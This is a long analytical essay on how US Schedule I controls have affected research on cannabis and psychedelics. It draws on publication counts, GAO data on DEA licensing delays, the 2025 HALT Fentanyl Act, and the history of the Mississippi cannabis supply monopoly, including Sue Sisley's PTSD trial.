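Cannabis and LSD have both been in Schedule I since 1970, but their literatures have developed very differently. *A bibliometric analysis of the cannabis and cannabinoid research literature* found 29,802 publications up to 2021, with an upward trend since the 1960s and a record in 2020. *Harnessing machine learning and multivariate analysis to explore global trends* found 37,444 documents from 1974 to 2024, with growth of 5.16% a year, or twelvefold over the half-century.

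*A Molecule-Resolved Bibliometric Analysis of PubMed-Indexed Psychedelic Research (2015–2025)* (Pastuszak, Jakuszkowiak-Wojten and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,497 PubMed records for LSD for all years to October 2025. The databases and search terms differ, so the ratio of more than twenty to one is only rough. But such a large gap between drugs in the same schedule means that something other than the schedule strongly influences how much research a drug receives. Popularity is an obvious candidate, since cannabis has far more users than LSD, and so more patients, more harm to investigate and more public interest.

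Much of this research also avoids the scheduling restrictions, because scientists who survey cannabis users or analyse hospital records do not possess the drug and need no DEA registration. The two journals with the most cannabis papers, *Drug and Alcohol Dependence* and *Addictive Behaviors*, specialise in addiction, where such methods are common, although together they published less than 4% of the total.

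In Michigan Medicine's *What does cannabis 'rescheduling' mean for science and society?*, however, the addiction psychologist Mark Ilgen says randomised trials that involve giving people cannabis have been "almost impossible" for independent American researchers. This is compatible with the growing number of publications. If rules stop 20 trials a year while the number of surveys rises by 200, the total still rises by 180, even though the trials are probably the studies that patients and doctors most need.

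### Ketamine, cocaine and MDMA

Comparing drugs in different schedules seems a more direct way to measure the effect of Schedule I. The figures of Pastuszak and colleagues for ketamine and three Schedule I drugs can be split at the end of 2020:

| Drug | US schedule | Papers before 2021 | Papers from 2021 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | III | 3,483 | 2,221 |
| LSD | I | 974 | 523 |
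| DMT | I | 499 | 548 |
| Psilocybin | I | 260 | 739 |

Before 2021 there were 13 papers on ketamine for every one on psilocybin. Since then the ratio has been three to one. Neither drug changed schedule during this time, so scheduling cannot explain the change, and the earlier ratio is not a valid measure of how much Schedule I reduces research.

Ketamine also had the advantage of being an approved anaesthetic before it was scheduled, so hospitals stocked it and doctors could give it to patients. Because accepted medical use helps decide a drug's schedule, any comparison of Schedule III with Schedule I is largely a comparison of approved medicines with unapproved drugs. Counts of licences have the same problem. The Transmitter's *What Trump's psychedelics executive order means for basic neuroscience* reports that in March 2026 about 900 researchers had a DEA licence for Schedule I drugs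 and nearly 8,700 had one for Schedules II to V. Schedules II to V cover much of ordinary medicine, including most strong painkillers and sedatives, so they would attract more researchers even if the paperwork were identical.

Cocaine is a Schedule II drug with a large illegal market. *Global cocaine intoxication research trends during 1975–2015* (Zyoud, Waring and colleagues, 2017) maps four decades of papers on cocaine poisoning. The number of such papers follows the spread of cocaine use and the emergencies it causes, so it doesn't show whether Schedule II makes it easier to test a drug as a treatment.

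MDMA is a more useful case because it went from unscheduled to the strictest schedule on a known date. *A Review of 3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine (MDMA)-Assisted Psychotherapy* reports that the psychotherapist Leo Zeff first encountered the drug in 1976 and gave it to thousands of patients while it was legal. Therapists wanted to keep it among themselves, but it spread to clubs and parties as Ecstasy. The DEA announced in 1984 that it intended to ban MDMA, and in May 1985 it placed the drug in Schedule I as an emergency measure. *3,4-Methylenedioxymethamphetamine (MDMA)-Assisted Therapy in Hawaii* notes that the DEA's own judge recommended Schedule III.

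Research on MDMA expanded after the 1985 ban, but most of it was about harm. Solmi and colleagues identified two groups of papers on the drug's side effects, with 441 papers in total and average dates of 1990 and 2001. Another 95 papers concern therapy, with an average date of 2010. The spread of Ecstasy probably caused both the ban and the interest in the drug's dangers, so the increase in papers after 1985 doesn't show that putting a drug in Schedule I increases research on it.

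Research on therapy was slow to start. The FDA and DEA did not approve an American trial of MDMA-assisted therapy until 2004, and the results appeared in 2011, 26 years after the ban. Schedule I was probably not the only cause of the delay. The therapists of the early 1980s had published little about their patients and were not running controlled trials, and no company had a patent that would have made such trials worth paying for. The first trial would probably have come sooner without the ban, but we can't estimate how much sooner from the publication counts.

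### A revival without rescheduling

Research on psychedelics began to revive in the 1990s, and the drugs stayed in Schedule I throughout the revival. Scheduling alone was therefore not enough to prevent the research.

The revival in the total count is smaller than it looks. Solmi and colleagues report growth from 190 papers in 1990 to 1,538 in 2021, or 7% a year. But the count more than doubled to 408 in 1991 alone. Web of Science includes keywords only from 1991, so the search probably missed some papers published before then. Measured from 1991, growth was about 4.5% a year. If science as a whole grew by 4% a year, the field increased its share of all papers by only about 16% in thirty years.

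The increase in psilocybin papers is too large for an indexing change to explain. Pastuszak and colleagues found 12 papers from 2015, 187 from 2024 and 194 from the first ten months of 2025, a sixteenfold rise.

Many of these papers, however, report no new experiment. *Psilocybin for clinical indications* reviewed 193 studies, more than half of them from 2021 to 2023. Systematic reviews made up 37% and randomised controlled trials 12%, or about three reviews for every trial. Some of the studies also reused the same participants. Evidence about patients therefore accumulated more slowly than the number of papers suggests.

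Regulators' attitudes changed first, with the FDA's more even-handed policy of 1989 to 1995. That timing fits the return of LSD and psilocybin trials around 2000, but psilocybin studies did not begin to rise steeply until 2014 to 2017. The FDA's fairer treatment may have been necessary for the revival, but it was not enough to produce one quickly.

Funding is the better explanation for the later growth. The Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies, a non-profit founded in 1986, has raised over $130 million for research on psychedelics and cannabis. Carhart-Harris and colleagues note that much of the research relied on philanthropy and other non-industry funding because LSD and psilocybin are off patent or occur in nature. The psychiatrist Scott Thompson told The Transmitter that the National Institutes of Health "have been absent from the field". Early results also attracted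 more researchers and donors, so funding was partly a result of the revival as well as a cause.

Most of the growth came before the licensing rules changed much. The HALT Fentanyl Act created a faster route for Schedule I research in July 2025, after psilocybin papers had risen more than fifteenfold. In the spring of 2026, Alex Kwan, a biomedical engineer who studies psilocybin, said approvals could still take up to a year. Kwan and the neuroscientist Shawn Lockery said they often hear from colleagues who want to study psychedelics but find the licensing process intimidating.

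The revival is strong evidence that Schedule I slowed research but did not prohibit it. Under the project rule given earlier, private donors covered the costs and promising results raised the value of a project, until more projects were worth doing despite the delay. If Kwan and Lockery's colleagues are typical, the field would still be larger today with simpler licences, even though it is growing fast.

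By late 2026 psilocybin was close to approval while still in Schedule I. In April President Trump ordered the FDA to speed up its review of psychedelics and set aside at least $50 million for state research programmes. Compass Pathways, which is developing psilocybin for treatment-resistant depression, finished submitting its application for approval in November (Kuntz 2026, *NDA Submission Complete*). The non-profit Usona Institute may have applied earlier (Parrish 2026, *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*), but the FDA had not yet approved either treatment.

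### The search for a natural experiment

The choice of search terms can affect a publication count as much as a change in the law. Carhart-Harris and colleagues found 8,889 papers on classic psychedelics in PubMed in 2020. Pastuszak and colleagues searched the same database more than five years later and found 3,630 records for LSD, DMT, psilocybin and psilocin combined. The earlier search also included mescaline and general terms such as "psychedelic". Abbreviations can inflate a count, because DMT also stands for "disease-modifying therapy", a common term for drugs against multiple sclerosis. Such errors matter less for trends within one search, provided the proportion of irrelevant papers stays the same.

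A better search would not solve the main problem, the lack of an untreated comparison group. The 1971 treaty covers most of the world, so few countries could serve as controls. The drugs that governments chose for Schedule I were also rising in popularity and had medical prospects that looked poor, and both factors would have affected research even without scheduling.

Economists often handle this kind of problem with a natural experiment, in which a rule changes at a known time for some people or places but not for others. No published study appears to use scheduling dates in this way to measure the effect on research. A review by Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues, described in Medical Xpress' *Rescheduling drugs to lower risk of abuse can reduce use, dangers* (2021), instead collected evidence on what happens to drug use and harm after a drug moves to a stricter schedule. Even for these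 outcomes, the reviewers found it hard to separate the effect of scheduling from that of other measures governments took at the same time.

The nearest substitute uses state cannabis laws. *Legalization and Innovation in the Cannabis Market* (Wang and Chan, 2024) compared changes in states that legalised cannabis with changes over the same years in states that did so later or not at all. The published version covers 2000 to 2020. According to UMass Amherst's *Not Your Parents' Cannabis*, it found that legalising recreational use led to about 4.4 more cannabis patent applications per state each year, nearly triple the previous number. Most were for products such as vaporisers and edibles, or for production methods. Clinical trials did not increase by a statistically significant amount.

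Wang and Chan attribute the difference mainly to Schedule I, which still applied to trials in every state. Running a trial usually requires possessing cannabis, whereas filing a patent does not. This is plausible, but legalisation also created a market for vaporisers and edibles and no comparable market for trial results, so patents might have risen faster than trials even without federal controls. Wang and Chan also mention limited funding and stigma as barriers in an article that Cannabis Equipment News reprinted as *Cannabis Legalization Spurs Innovation, but Not Always in Ways That Benefit Patients*.

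The 2024 working paper reported that recreational legalisation increased trials as well as patents, but the revised version found no statistically significant effect on trials. The earlier finding is therefore weak evidence, though the revised result does not rule out a modest effect, because states run few trials. Even a firm result would measure the effect of state laws that left the federal schedule in place, not the effect of the schedule.

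A DEA proposal may provide a more direct test. It would put DOI, a hallucinogen that laboratories use to study serotonin receptors, in Schedule I. In June 2025 a DEA judge ruled in favour of the proposal while acknowledging that the change would "result in research harm". The agency had not acted on the ruling by April 2026. If it schedules DOI, researchers could compare publication counts for DOI and similar uncontrolled compounds before and after the change, allowing for any laboratories that switch between them.

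## Official records of how long drug research approvals take

Scientists who applied between 2018 and 2020 to study new drugs chemically related to fentanyl typically waited 56 days for an answer after the DEA had a complete application. Researchers who run psychedelic trials say it can take one to two years, or longer, to go from a written protocol to the first dose. Both figures can be right, because the DEA's review is only one of several steps and the 56 days exclude the time before the application was complete.

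### The steps before a first dose

*Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs* (Barnett, Vest and colleagues, 2024) describes the process of setting up such a program at an American medical centre. The team includes a former FDA employee, a former DEA employee and scientists who have run psychedelic studies.

Researchers first need approval within their own institution, from an ethics committee for a trial or an animal care committee for work on animals. The hospital also has to find rooms for treatment and for storing the drug, which can take from several months to more than a year. Many states then require their own licence for controlled drugs, and the DEA will not approve an application there until the state has issued it. Massachusetts, however, asks for the DEA licence number on its own form, so applicants have to work with both offices to resolve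 the deadlock.

A trial also needs an IND. The FDA has 30 days to object, and it can send questions with only a day or two left. If the answers don't satisfy the agency, it puts the trial on hold, and it can take another 30 days to respond after the researcher addresses its concerns. The application must still describe how the drug is made, the requirement that stopped Harold Abramson in the 1960s. Today a manufacturer can file this information with the FDA and give an applicant a letter permitting its use. Barnett and colleagues call this by far the easiest route, but the applicant still has to find a willing supplier.

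The researcher then applies to the DEA, submitting the protocol, the approvals already obtained, a plan for storing and destroying the drug, and the registrations of the companies in the supply chain. DEA headquarters checks that the application is complete and sends it to the FDA, which judges the study's scientific merit and the researcher's qualifications. For a trial, this is the FDA's second review of the same protocol. Meanwhile, a DEA field office inspects the site and checks the backgrounds of everyone who will handle the drug, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2024).

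Doctors need only store the drug in a locked, solidly built cabinet, while scientists without a medical licence face more complex requirements. Local inspectors differ considerably in how they interpret the rules. Moving the drug to a building outside the registered address may require a police escort, and the DEA has refused to let some sites move it at all.

A registered researcher must still obtain the drug. If it comes from abroad, the importer needs a permit, which usually takes about 30 days. The importer can request the permit only once the drug is on the researcher's registration. Five states also require an out-of-state distributor to hold a local pharmacy licence, which can add several months.

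Researchers must renew their registration every year and have it modified to increase the amount of a drug, change the protocol or add another drug. Adding a drug requires the same documents as a first application. Barnett and colleagues advise against applying for two additional drugs at once, because the DEA's computer system can't approve them separately and a problem with one delays the other. A laboratory that wants to compare three psychedelics may therefore have to wait for three approvals in a row.

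### Twenty-eight applications

The best official timings are in GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). They cover only 28 applications, all to study fentanyl-related substances, from February 2018 to January 2020. Nine were for new registrations and 19 for changes to existing ones. The DEA did not give the auditors detailed timelines for the rest of Schedule I.

| Stage | Limit in the regulations | Median | Range |
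|---|---|---|---|
| From first submission to complete application | None | 2 days | 0–120 days |
| From complete application to dispatch to the FDA | 7 days | 5 days | 0–75 days |
| FDA review | 21 days (laboratory) or 30 days (clinical) | 29 days | 8–141 days |
| From complete application to final answer | Not given | 56 days | 19–216 days |

The typical wait was short compared with the length of a research project. Under the formula given earlier for recurring delays, a 56-day wait before every three-year step would reduce a field's progress by just under 5%. A wait of 216 days, the longest in the table, would reduce it by about 16%. But if a laboratory needed a modification after every year of work and had to stop while it waited, the median wait would reduce its progress by 13%. DEA officials say that researchers typically go through several modifications as the amounts they use change.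 The median wait was also longer for modifications than for new registrations, so researchers with experience of the system did not get faster answers.

GAO concluded that the FDA's median review time was within the legal limit. It was within the 30-day limit for clinical studies, but GAO lists the projects' purposes as detection, synthesis and pharmacology, which sound like laboratory work. If the projects were laboratory work, the 21-day limit applied and the FDA usually missed it.

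The DEA approved all 28 applicants, but they were an unusual group. Of the 27 who still had an active registration in June 2020, 13 were working on ways to detect the drugs, six were doing pharmacology for the DEA, and only eight were doing other synthesis or pharmacology. Those working for the agency presumably knew what it wanted in an application, and the government had an urgent interest in fentanyl. A university team wanting to test LSD could reasonably expect a slower and less certain review.

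DEA officials attribute much of the delay to applicants. They told GAO that 70% of the registration applications submitted in 2019 were incomplete at first, often because they did not name the drug's source or prove that the state and institution had approved the work. In 2024 they again said the longest delay is typically the wait for missing documents. The fentanyl applications do not fit this account well, since half were complete within two days, though one took 120 days. With 70% of applications incomplete, the form or its instructions are probably also at fault. The officials acknowledged that researchers were confused and that the agency could explain the requirements better.

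Officials at the National Institutes of Health told GAO that getting all the approvals can take more than a year. A 56-day DEA review would be about 15% of one year, or 8% of the two years that some psychedelic trials need, so most of the wait would remain even if the DEA answered every application the day it arrived. Much of it would also remain if the drug were unscheduled, because any trial of an unapproved drug needs ethics committee approval, an IND and somewhere to treat patients. Nobody has published a comparable figure for unscheduled drugs, so the share of the one to two years that is due to Schedule I is unknown.

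### Registrations, fees and staff

GAO's 2024 report gives the number of Schedule I research registrations for each fiscal year, which runs from October to September:

| Fiscal year | New registrations | New, for psilocybin | Active registrations | Active, for psilocybin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 153 | 4 | 693 | 32 |
| 2019 | 189 | 11 | 820 | 47 |
| 2020 | 113 | 16 | 832 | 65 |
| 2021 | 120 | 26 | 804 | 100 |
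| 2022 | 134 | 39 | 819 | 148 |
| 2023 (to March) | 71 | 28 | 842 | 181 |

Between 2018 and March 2023, the total number of Schedule I research registrations rose by 149, and so did the number that covered psilocybin. The number that did not cover psilocybin was 661 at both dates. But the DEA approved only 120 new psilocybin registrations after 2018, so at least 29 of the additional 149 probably belonged to scientists who already had a Schedule I registration and added psilocybin to it.

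Registrations depend on much besides the rules. The licensing law did not change in these years, so the increase fits the earlier explanation that money and promising results drove the revival. New registrations of all kinds also fell by 40% in fiscal year 2020, when the pandemic closed many laboratories.

These counts cover approvals but not applications, so they can't give a success rate for Schedule I as a whole. They also don't show how long applicants waited.

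The DEA's registration fee for researchers is small, at $296, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026). David Nutt reports that a British licence cost £3,000 and took about a year, but his figures come from one research group, while GAO used the DEA's own data, so comparing them does not show how much slower Britain was. Nutt adds that British law sets no minimum quantity, so brain-imaging researchers needed a licence even for tracers that contained trillionths of a gram of a drug, far too little to affect anyone.

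The inspector general's audit, published in July 2026, examined how the DEA registers doctors and other practitioners, not how it reviews research. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that research reviews have become faster since GAO's data ended in 2020. In July 2025, after a hiring freeze, the DEA had filled 81 of its 100 registration specialist posts. Diversion investigators, who also inspect research sites, were helping with the specialists' workload, and the agency said this could not last. The audit does not report whether research inspections suffered.

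Researchers' complaints are mostly about how the DEA runs the system. GAO interviewed four organisations involved in psilocybin research for its 2024 report. A large university objected to needing a separate licence for each building in a single study, which the DEA defended as a safeguard against theft in transit. Another interviewee said that emails to DEA headquarters bounced or went unanswered. A sponsor said it had tried to help a researcher with a DEA order form by sharing screens, because the agency would not discuss the form with the sponsor. But one researcher praised the local DEA office as responsive, and another interviewee considered the inventory records normal for any laboratory. Four organisations are too few to show how common these experiences are.

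### When a ban covers a whole chemical class

A researcher can also start work legally without a licence and later need one. This is a particular risk with class-wide scheduling, in which a government bans every compound that fits a chemical description, including compounds nobody has made yet. Governments use it because traffickers can change a molecule slightly to get around a ban on a named drug.

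Nutt's group lost its project on MDMA-like compounds for Parkinson's disease in this way. His other British example is the ban on ketamine's chemical relatives, which followed one or two of them reaching recreational users, though Nutt says nobody died. Researchers had been developing such compounds for pain and depression because they wanted a safer substitute for ketamine, which can cause dependence and bladder damage. The ban made this research much harder.

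The DEA created the American fentanyl class by temporary order in February 2018. The class covered any compound that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five types of chemical change, unless another rule already controlled it. GAO estimated that this could include thousands of substances with unknown effects. Before the order, the health department confirmed that no approved drug application or active investigational new drug application (IND) involved a compound in the class. The order therefore did not interrupt any clinical trial, though that check would not have detected preclinical laboratory work.

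It is hard to tell how many useful compounds the class contains. The DEA had already scheduled by name 31 fentanyl analogues that would otherwise have fitted the description, and five of them (16%) had a medical use, including remifentanil, a painkiller for surgery. By March 2021 the health department had analysed 15 members of the class and found that all had a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Neither sample is representative, because the 31 included drugs that companies had developed as medicines, while the 15 had come to the DEA's attention through forensic laboratories, which test what the police seize.

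The health department would have preferred a definition that also considered how a compound acts in the body, like the one Congress used for synthetic cannabinoids in 2012. That would have put fewer harmless compounds in Schedule I. The DEA objected that nobody could know whether a new compound was legal until someone had tested it. DEA officials also said that scheduling a class could make research easier, since a scientist with a protocol for the whole class might be able to study new members without a modification each time. This would help scientists who already have a registration.

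Compounds can leave Schedule I, but slowly. The DEA temporarily scheduled two fentanyl analogues in 1985 and released them in 1986, after further study found no evidence of abuse potential. A federal interagency working group wanted to require the DEA to act within 90 days of the health department finding that a member of the fentanyl class had no abuse potential. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) permanently placed the fentanyl class in Schedule I, but the relevant section contains no such deadline. The wider scheduling process has problems too. *Federal Watchdog Agency Says Drug Scheduling Process Has 'Gaps'* (Angell, 2026) reports that GAO called on agencies in September 2026 to improve how they evaluate substances.

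Scheduling by name can also cover a compound that researchers are studying. In August 2026 the DEA went ahead with an emergency order to place SR-17018 in Schedule I. The opioid came out of publicly funded research into safer treatments for pain and dependence. Students for Sensible Drug Policy, a network that campaigns against the war on drugs, warned in *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026) that the order could obstruct that research.

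Under the 2025 Act, scientists in this position who already have a Schedule I registration can keep working with a newly scheduled drug if they apply within 90 days to add it. They can continue until they withdraw the application or the DEA formally proposes to refuse it. The working group had recommended the same protection for anyone with a Schedule II registration, but Congress did not include this. A similar rule in Britain would not have saved Nutt's Parkinson's project, because some of its sites had no licence.

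### A faster route without instructions

The HALT Fentanyl Act also created the notice procedure described earlier, which lets some researchers start 30 days after they notify the DEA. They must name the drug and quantity, give an IND or grant number, and show that they have state permission. The DEA does not review the protocol. For a trial, the FDA still does its first review of the study but no longer does a second.

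The new route is open only to projects with an investigational new drug (IND) application or funding from the federal health, defence or veterans' departments, so a laboratory scientist funded by a private donor usually still has to use the old route.

A 30-day wait saves the typical applicant a modest amount of time, as it is 26 days shorter than the median in GAO's data. But it is 186 days shorter than the longest wait, so the greater benefit may be that researchers know when they can hire staff and book patients. The Act also deals with several complaints GAO heard. One registration can cover all of an institution's sites in the same city or county, colleagues can work under it, and a researcher who needs more of a drug can send a supplementary notice. Registered researchers can make small quantities of the drug they study without a manufacturer's licence, but they may not grow marijuana.

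Congress gave the Attorney General until 16 January 2026 to issue rules under the HALT Fentanyl Act. In February, BrainFutures' *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026) reported that the deadline had passed without rules or guidance. The Act was already in force, but researchers did not know how or where to send a notice. According to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Cassidy, King Press DOJ on Status of Bipartisan HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026), three senators, two of whom had led the bill, wrote to the Justice Department on 10 July. They asked when the rules would appear and whether an electronic portal existed, and requested answers by the end of the month.

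The rules had still not appeared by 4 December 2026. DEA's list of regulations and notices since July includes many new scheduling orders, but no title refers to the new research procedures. The closest match is a "technical amendment" of 4 November on how applicants amend their applications.

SSDP's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) says that members of its science committee notified the Attorney General that they intended to study Schedule I drugs under their existing Schedule II licences, and received no help. SSDP opposed the Act's permanent ban and is not neutral, but its account fits what the senators and BrainFutures describe. Researchers who start on day 31 may be within the law, but they would be relying on their own reading of it while holding a drug that is otherwise a crime to possess. They might also struggle to buy any. For newly scheduled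 drugs, the Act makes a copy of the researcher's application sufficient proof of authority for suppliers, but the section on notices has no equivalent provision.

The DEA has put at least one part of the Act into practice. In May 2026 it placed CUMYL-PEGACLONE in Schedule I, and PolicyRisk's *DEA Bans Bizarre Chemical* reports that the order lets registered researchers continue their research if they apply within 90 days. They file an ordinary application, so this provision requires no new portal or procedure.

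The missing rules also undermine the comparison of eligible and ineligible projects suggested earlier. Congress eased the requirements in July 2025, but the delay in issuing the rules has created uncertainty that offsets much of the benefit. Few researchers can have benefited from the change so far. If eligible projects grow no faster than others in 2026, that would be weak evidence about whether a 30-day notice helps research.

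### Scientists who never apply

DEA officials told GAO in 2021 that the 819 active registrations showed that scientists interested in Schedule I drugs were able to study them. But anyone who gave up before applying would be missing from that number and from the 28 approvals out of 28 for the fentanyl class.

GAO found a researcher at a small institution who had no Schedule I registration because the institution could not afford staff to manage the process and he could not manage it alone. Some large universities have compliance offices for this purpose. Research organisations also told GAO that students and junior scientists, who have the least time to spare for permits, choose drugs that need no Schedule I registration. They may then work on those drugs for their whole careers.

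Published accounts have a similar bias, because people who got through the process write most of them. Rick Strassman, for example, wrote about the hurdles to his DMT study after he had cleared them. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the obstacles are "likely surmountable" at most academic medical centres. They are probably right about centres like their own, but their conclusion applies less clearly to a small college with no research pharmacy.

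SSDP is collecting stories from scientists whose work has suffered because of scheduling. These may identify obstacles that officials have overlooked, but they can't show how common those obstacles are, because SSDP is asking only for bad experiences. Finding that out would require asking a random sample of neuroscientists and psychiatrists, most of whom have never applied, which projects they had considered and why they dropped them. Even then, many would have had several reasons. A scientist who avoided psilocybin in 2010 might truthfully blame the licence, the lack of grants and the risk to her reputation, and she might have avoided it even if no licence had been required.

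## One legal supplier of cannabis for American research

A scientist with a DEA registration still needs a legal supplier. For more than half a century, Americans who wanted to test the cannabis plant in people had only one lawful domestic source, a farm at the University of Mississippi under federal contract. This restriction slowed clinical trials and nearly ruled out developing American-grown cannabis as a medicine, though it had little effect on surveys and other research that did not involve supplying cannabis.

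### How one farm supplied the whole country

The University of Mississippi began growing cannabis for the government in 1968. The National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), founded in 1974, took over the contract and periodically put it out to bid, but the university kept winning. It had a monopoly because NIDA hired only one grower and the DEA refused to register any other grower without a NIDA contract.

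The 1961 drug treaty did not clearly require a single grower. According to DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), the treaty requires a government that allows cannabis growing to register the growers, limit how much they grow, buy their whole harvest and monopolise the wholesale trade. These conditions require a single buyer but do not limit the number of growers.

Researchers with private funding also needed permission to buy from Mississippi. Under guidance that the health department issued in 1999, reviewers at the Public Health Service had to approve the study even if the FDA had already cleared it. Mississippi did not choose its own customers, whereas Sandoz had done so in the 1960s. The Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS, 2014), a non-profit that helped fund the psychedelic revival, was campaigning against the review. It points out that no other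 Schedule I drug had this extra review, so in one respect cannabis was harder to study than heroin.

The Mississippi farm supplied cannabis with different amounts of THC, the main intoxicating compound, and CBD, which does not intoxicate. It also supplied a placebo with almost none of either. A standard product with a matching placebo is useful in a trial, but the farm's strongest cannabis was weak by market standards. The batch used in one trial was nominally 12% THC, but an independent laboratory twice measured it at 9%. State-licensed shops commonly sell cannabis with around 20% THC, along with edibles and vaporiser oils.

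A company that wanted to sell cannabis as a medicine had a bigger problem. MAPS explains that NIDA's cannabis was for research only, while the FDA requires the large final trials, known as phase 3, to use the same product the company intends to sell. Mississippi's cannabis could therefore support early trials but not an application for approval. Epidiolex, the first medicine purified from cannabis to win FDA approval, came from a British company that grew its own plants.

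### Sue Sisley's ten-year trial

The doctor Sue Sisley wanted to test whether smoked cannabis relieves post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in military veterans. MAPS sponsored the trial and opened an IND in 2010. The FDA was mainly concerned that participants would take the cannabis at home, according to MAPS's *Trials and Tribulations*. The agency cleared a revised plan about six weeks after receiving it. The later steps took much longer:

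| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2011 | FDA clears the trial | – |
| September 2011 | Public Health Service refuses the purchase of cannabis | 4½ months |
| 24 October 2013 | MAPS resubmits the plan | 25 months |
| 14 March 2014 | Public Health Service approves | 4½ months |
| April 2016 | DEA approves | 25 months |
| August 2016 | Trial starts | 4 months |
| 17 March 2021 | Results appear | 4 years 7 months |

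Almost five years passed between the FDA's clearance and the DEA's approval. The Public Health Service had the plan for only about nine months of that time, but its refusal led to a much longer interruption. For part of that interruption, the trial also lacked the approval it needed from the University of Arizona's ethics board, which came in October 2012. Delivery of the cannabis added at most the four months between the DEA's approval and the start of the trial.

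The second 25-month gap is harder to blame on regulators. In March 2014 the trial still had no funding. Later that year the university ended Sisley's employment, which left the trial without a site. Colorado's health department eventually gave the trial about $2.2 million. By the time the DEA approved the study, the team had planned new sites in Phoenix and at Johns Hopkins University, according to MAPS's *DEA Approves First-Ever Trial of Medical Marijuana for PTSD in Veterans* (2016).

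Sisley said in 2014 that the Public Health Service review had delayed the research by three years. Tucson Weekly later blamed the university for a delay of at least three years. Only five years passed between the FDA's clearance and the DEA's approval, so the delays overlapped if both figures refer to that period. Removing the review would probably have saved less than three years, because the trial also needed money. But funders may have been reluctant to commit $2 million to a trial that could not obtain its drug.

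The health department abolished the extra review in June 2015, too late to help Sisley. Recruitment also took time, and in May 2018 the team still needed 19 more veterans (Healio, 2018).

*The short-term impact of 3 smoked cannabis preparations versus placebo* (Bonn-Miller, Sisley and colleagues, 2021) found that PTSD symptoms improved in all four groups over three weeks, but none of the three active preparations did significantly better than the placebo. MAPS (2021) suggested that the quality of the cannabis might explain why the results were less impressive than veterans' own reports.

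That is possible, but the trial was also small. Only 76 veterans completed the first stage, about 19 in each group. With groups of this size, a direct comparison with placebo would detect a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations less than a quarter of the time. Bonn-Miller and colleagues reported an 82% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, but their figure appears to fit a test for much larger differences between groups. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether stronger cannabis would have worked, or even whether Mississippi's had a modest benefit.

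Drug control affected the study's design as well as its date. Participants could use up to 1.8 grams a day, a limit the team attributed to the drug's Schedule I status and to participants taking it at home. They had to return any unused cannabis each week so staff could weigh it.

### Lyle Craker's application

Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to break the monopoly by growing research cannabis himself. He began working with MAPS on the plan in 1999 and applied to the DEA in 2001. A DEA administrative law judge recommended approval in 2007, but the agency refused in January 2009. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013.

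American law allows the DEA to limit the number of growers if the existing ones can meet legitimate demand under adequately competitive conditions. The DEA argued that Mississippi produced enough and that bidding for NIDA's contract provided the competition. It also argued that another grower outside NIDA's system would conflict with the 1961 treaty.

One weakness of the adequacy argument was that orders to the Mississippi farm understated demand. A company that wanted to sell a cannabis medicine had little reason to order a product it could not take through phase 3. The farm could therefore fill every order it received and still leave many researchers without the cannabis they needed. In this way, the effective ban on other growers caused much of the difficulty for people running trials.

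### New growers and a new law

In August 2016 the DEA reversed its policy and said it would register more growers. MAPS welcomed this as the end of a 48-year monopoly. In March 2021, more than four and a half years later, MAPS was still complaining that Mississippi had the only licence.

The same treaty was one reason for the delay. Justice Department lawyers concluded in June 2018 that it required the DEA itself to buy the growers' crops and control their sale. In December 2020 the agency finished regulations under which it buys each crop, resells it to registered purchasers and charges the grower a fee. It began to register new growers in 2021, and Sisley's Scottsdale Research Institute was one of the first. The total had reached seven by March 2023. DEA (2026) lists registration notices from October 2026 that name both the institute and Mississippi's research centre.

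Congress changed the rules again in December 2022 with the Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act, which set up separate procedures for registering cannabis researchers and growers. The DEA has 60 days after receiving a complete research application to approve it or ask for more information. The Act also prevents the health department from bringing back the extra review that delayed Sisley's trial.

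It is unclear whether these reforms have led to more trials. According to the DEA, the number of people registered to study cannabis, its extracts or THC rose 41%, from 384 in January 2017 to 542 in January 2019. New growers can't explain this increase, because the DEA had not yet registered any. The figures also count researchers, not completed studies, and many of these researchers may have been working on CBD or on laboratory questions.

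No one appears to have published a comparison of the number of American cannabis trials before and after 2021. Barkholtz and Naviaux (2026), in *Bridging the Regulatory Chasm in Investigator‐Initiated Human Subject Cannabis Research*, searched PubMed and the ClinicalTrials.gov registry in December 2025. They found that clinical research on cannabis was still limited compared with research on widely used psychoactive substances that are not scheduled, but a single search can't show whether the number of trials had grown. It is also early to look for results, because a trial that started with a new grower's cannabis in 2022 and took as long as Sisley's would be published in about 2027.

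Another obstacle can delay research even after a shortage ends, as happened with the follow-up to Sisley's trial. In 2021, MAPS applied to the state of Michigan for money to test high-THC cannabis in 360 veterans, and Michigan provided $12.9 million. But the FDA objected to participants smoking the drug, a dispute that more growers could not have shortened. The FDA cleared the trial, by then planned for about 320 veterans, only in late 2024, after three years of negotiation (Michigan Public, 2024). It eventually accepted that smoking was not an unreasonable risk for people with a serious condition who already smoked cannabis.

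### Marijuana's legal status in late 2026

In early December 2026, the Justice Department's April order still applied, so only FDA-approved products and state-licensed medical marijuana were in Schedule III. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, including products that states licensed only for recreational use and cannabis from federal research growers without a state medical licence. Synthetic THC also stayed in Schedule I, apart from products already moved to another schedule. The same plant could therefore be in either schedule, depending on its grower and the grower's licence.

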